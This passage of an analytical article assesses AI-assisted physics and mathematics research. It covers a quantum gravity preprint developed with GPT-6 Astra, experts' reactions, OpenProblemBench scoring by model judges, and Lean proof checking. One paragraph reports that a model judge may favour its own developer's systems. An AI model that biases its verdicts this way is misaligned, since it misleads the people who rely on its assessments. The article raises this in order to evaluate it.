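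His recovery of Einstein's equations is necessary but not very impressive, because he started from Einstein's theory, and the standard rule for making a theory quantum is designed to return the original in the classical limit. His black hole result is more impressive. Black hole entropy has a small correction that depends on the logarithm of the area, and he gets the same coefficient for it that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. Loop quantum gravity, an older approach, seems to give a different coefficient, so a theory can fail this test. But Sen's answer was already published, so it was available as a target.

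A synthesis must also reproduce ordinary quantum physics where gravity is negligible. The four-dimensional theory describes only empty space, with no electrons or light, so this cannot yet be checked. Xataka adds that nothing in the theory can currently be measured. Even a consistent version would therefore be another candidate alongside string theory and loop quantum gravity, and Science 2.0 points out that no experimental evidence favours any of the existing candidates.

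### Who did the work, and who has judged it

In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran says that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra in a detailed back-and-forth over many months. They used about 400 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books, although much of that was probably discarded work or the same material read repeatedly. He doesn't say there which calculations were Astra's or how many attempts failed.

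When discussing a different project in October, the scientist said that he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, try alternatives and revise arguments (Exame, 2026). If he worked the same way here, the idea for combining the theories came from him. The preprint would then be weak evidence that Astra can synthesise theories, even if everything in it is right.

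Both he and OpenAI have an interest in the result. He works for OpenAI, though the title page lists only his Stanford affiliation, and the company provided the computing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also linked quantum gravity to the company's goals. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation in September 2025 in which Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved quantum gravity, and could explain how, would count as artificial general intelligence. Deutsch said it would. These interests are a good reason to want judges from outside the company, though they don't make the preprint wrong.

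The first judgements were mostly harsh. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI znalazło rozwiązanie?* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim thinks the preprint doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems, though the list's value depends on whether those problems are real. Oppenheim backs a rival theory, so he has an interest in the outcome. His objections are still worth checking one by one, because a rival is often the most motivated to find a real mistake.

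Peter Woit called the preprint worthless nonsense and a publicity stunt. He said he had looked at thousands of papers with similar claims and that none had been confirmed. That is a fair reason to start out sceptical. If 1,000 such papers had all been wrong, the share of correct ones would probably be below 0.3%. But in a field with no decisive experiments, an unconfirmed paper isn't necessarily wrong, and a low starting probability doesn't show which step of the preprint's argument fails. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist, complained more specifically that the preprint has no testable hypotheses and overlaps with ideas already in print.

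Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was friendlier. He calls the preprint an interesting project and thinks the work in it would have taken years before AI. He also thinks it would have attracted less attention and less hostility without the AI connection. He worries that access to tokens will become a new source of inequality in science.

Rzeczpospolita gathered these reactions within days, too soon for anyone to have checked the whole argument. Without waiting for an experiment, specialists could calculate the scattering of two gravitons in the new theory, check whether the answer stays finite and independent of the coordinates, and try to replace the heuristic step with a proof. If the scattering calculation still gave an infinity, the main claim would fail.

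### Open problems without an answer key

Judging one preprint at a time is slow, and the sample depends on which results people choose to announce. *OpenProblemBench* avoids this selection by giving every system the same 82 unresolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, and counting failures as well as successes. Each system had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access.

One problem concerns an estimate that the chemist Linus Pauling devised for ice. It approximates the number of ways to put arrows on a network's links so that each point has as many arrows pointing in as out. The question is whether the estimate's error vanishes as the number of links per point grows, however large the network is. Astra gave a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the network's size, and all four model judges accepted it. Several other models proved only special cases or left a step unproved.

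The judges credited Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, an average of 11.5 out of 82, or 14.0%. They all agreed on only eight. With no reference solutions or expert marking, nobody knows how many of these verdicts are right. When real successes are rare, passing even a small share of wrong solutions can inflate the score substantially. If the judges pass 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, an observed rate of 14% means a true rate of 10%. If they pass 14% of wrong solutions, the true rate could be zero.

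The judges may also favour models from their own developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts (73%) to Astra and itself. The other three judges gave those two OpenAI models 37–42% of theirs. Sol may be biased, or it may be better at spotting flaws in the other systems' weaker answers. Astra came first with every judge, so its lead is more secure than the 14% figure.

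The researchers list most of these weaknesses and recommend adding human scores and having experts mark a sample. They also warn that a literature search may have missed an existing solution.

First Proof, a mathematics challenge that has run two rounds, is an expert-graded alternative to TheoPhysEval. Both use unpublished research-level problems, but Chandra and colleagues note that people assess whole proofs in First Proof, whereas their own program marks only final answers. In the first round, in February 2026, a group of mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research and kept their solutions secret while others tried to solve them. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's proofs were probably right, but withdrew one after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

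Expert graders caught an error there that the company's own review had missed. But expert grading keeps the test small, because marking more proofs takes more time from a few specialists. A system that solves five out of ten problems could have a true success rate of anywhere from 19% to 81%. The organisers had also already solved the problems, so a correct proof shows that a system can do research mathematics, but not that it has found something new. The most informative test would combine expert graders with unsolved problems.

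### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can also check a proof by writing it in Lean, an option physicists mostly lack. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from stated axioms by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not the author works for an AI company. *OpenProblemBench* cites an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids.

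Somebody still has to read the statement that Lean has checked, because it may be correct in Lean but mean something different from what a mathematician expects. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero in Lean, so $2-3=0$ is a theorem. Reading the statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof, though, and several people can do it independently. They also have to decide whether the result is new or interesting.

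Lean could also settle part of a dispute about physics, by checking whether a theory's axioms contradict one another in a particular way or whether the entropy formula follows from them. Astra ran Lean checks as part of Craig's project for this reason. But Lean can't show that the axioms describe our universe. Nordström's theory of gravity would have passed a proof checker, but it predicts that gravity doesn't bend starlight, and observations show that it does.

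### Why calculation has not yet brought a new theory

Chandra and colleagues write that agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Several explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Agents are poor at choosing and framing questions | They do much better when a good physicist chooses the question |
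| There is too little data | Advances come first where there are plenty of unexplained observations, and quantum gravity stays stuck |
| Checking a theory takes too long | Experts who recheck a random sample of old AI-written theories find good ones that everyone had overlooked |
| People direct agents towards stalled approaches | Projects that start from new approaches succeed more often |
| Capable agents are too recent | Accepted results appear over the next few years from work done with today's models |

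Chandra and colleagues stress the first explanation, and results from the invented worlds of DiscoverPhysics give it some support. Agents in these worlds could run experiments quickly and the evaluators knew the right answer, so neither missing data nor slow checking can explain why the models kept failing to find hidden structure. But those models were older than Astra, so the test needs repeating.

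The shortage of data is probably enough to explain why physicists haven't agreed on a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists with excellent judgement have tried for decades, so an agent with equally good judgement might fail too. High-temperature superconductivity is a better place to look for a difference between people and AI, because there is a great deal of data and still no accepted theory.

*Theoretical Physics Slop* raises a more pessimistic version of the third explanation. Woit argues that the field has no mechanism for recognising and suppressing bad work, and he expects AI to overwhelm the field with more of it. If he is right, a good theory might go unnoticed, and counting the breakthroughs that physicists agree on would underestimate what agents can do.

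The last explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because agreed breakthroughs are rare. Suppose the world's theorists together produce one a year on average, and AI agents had been equally productive for six months. We would expect half a breakthrough from the agents, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. The absence of a breakthrough so far is therefore only weak evidence that agents can't produce one.

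An experiment could separate some of these explanations sooner. In a field with plenty of data, physicists could choose the questions for 20 projects and agents could choose them for another 20, with the same agents doing all the work. A year later, specialists would judge the results without knowing who chose each question. If the physicists' questions led to much better work, the agents' choice of questions would be a large part of the problem. If both sets did equally badly, the cause would have to be something else, such as the difficulty of the field or the agents' ability to construct a theory from a good question.
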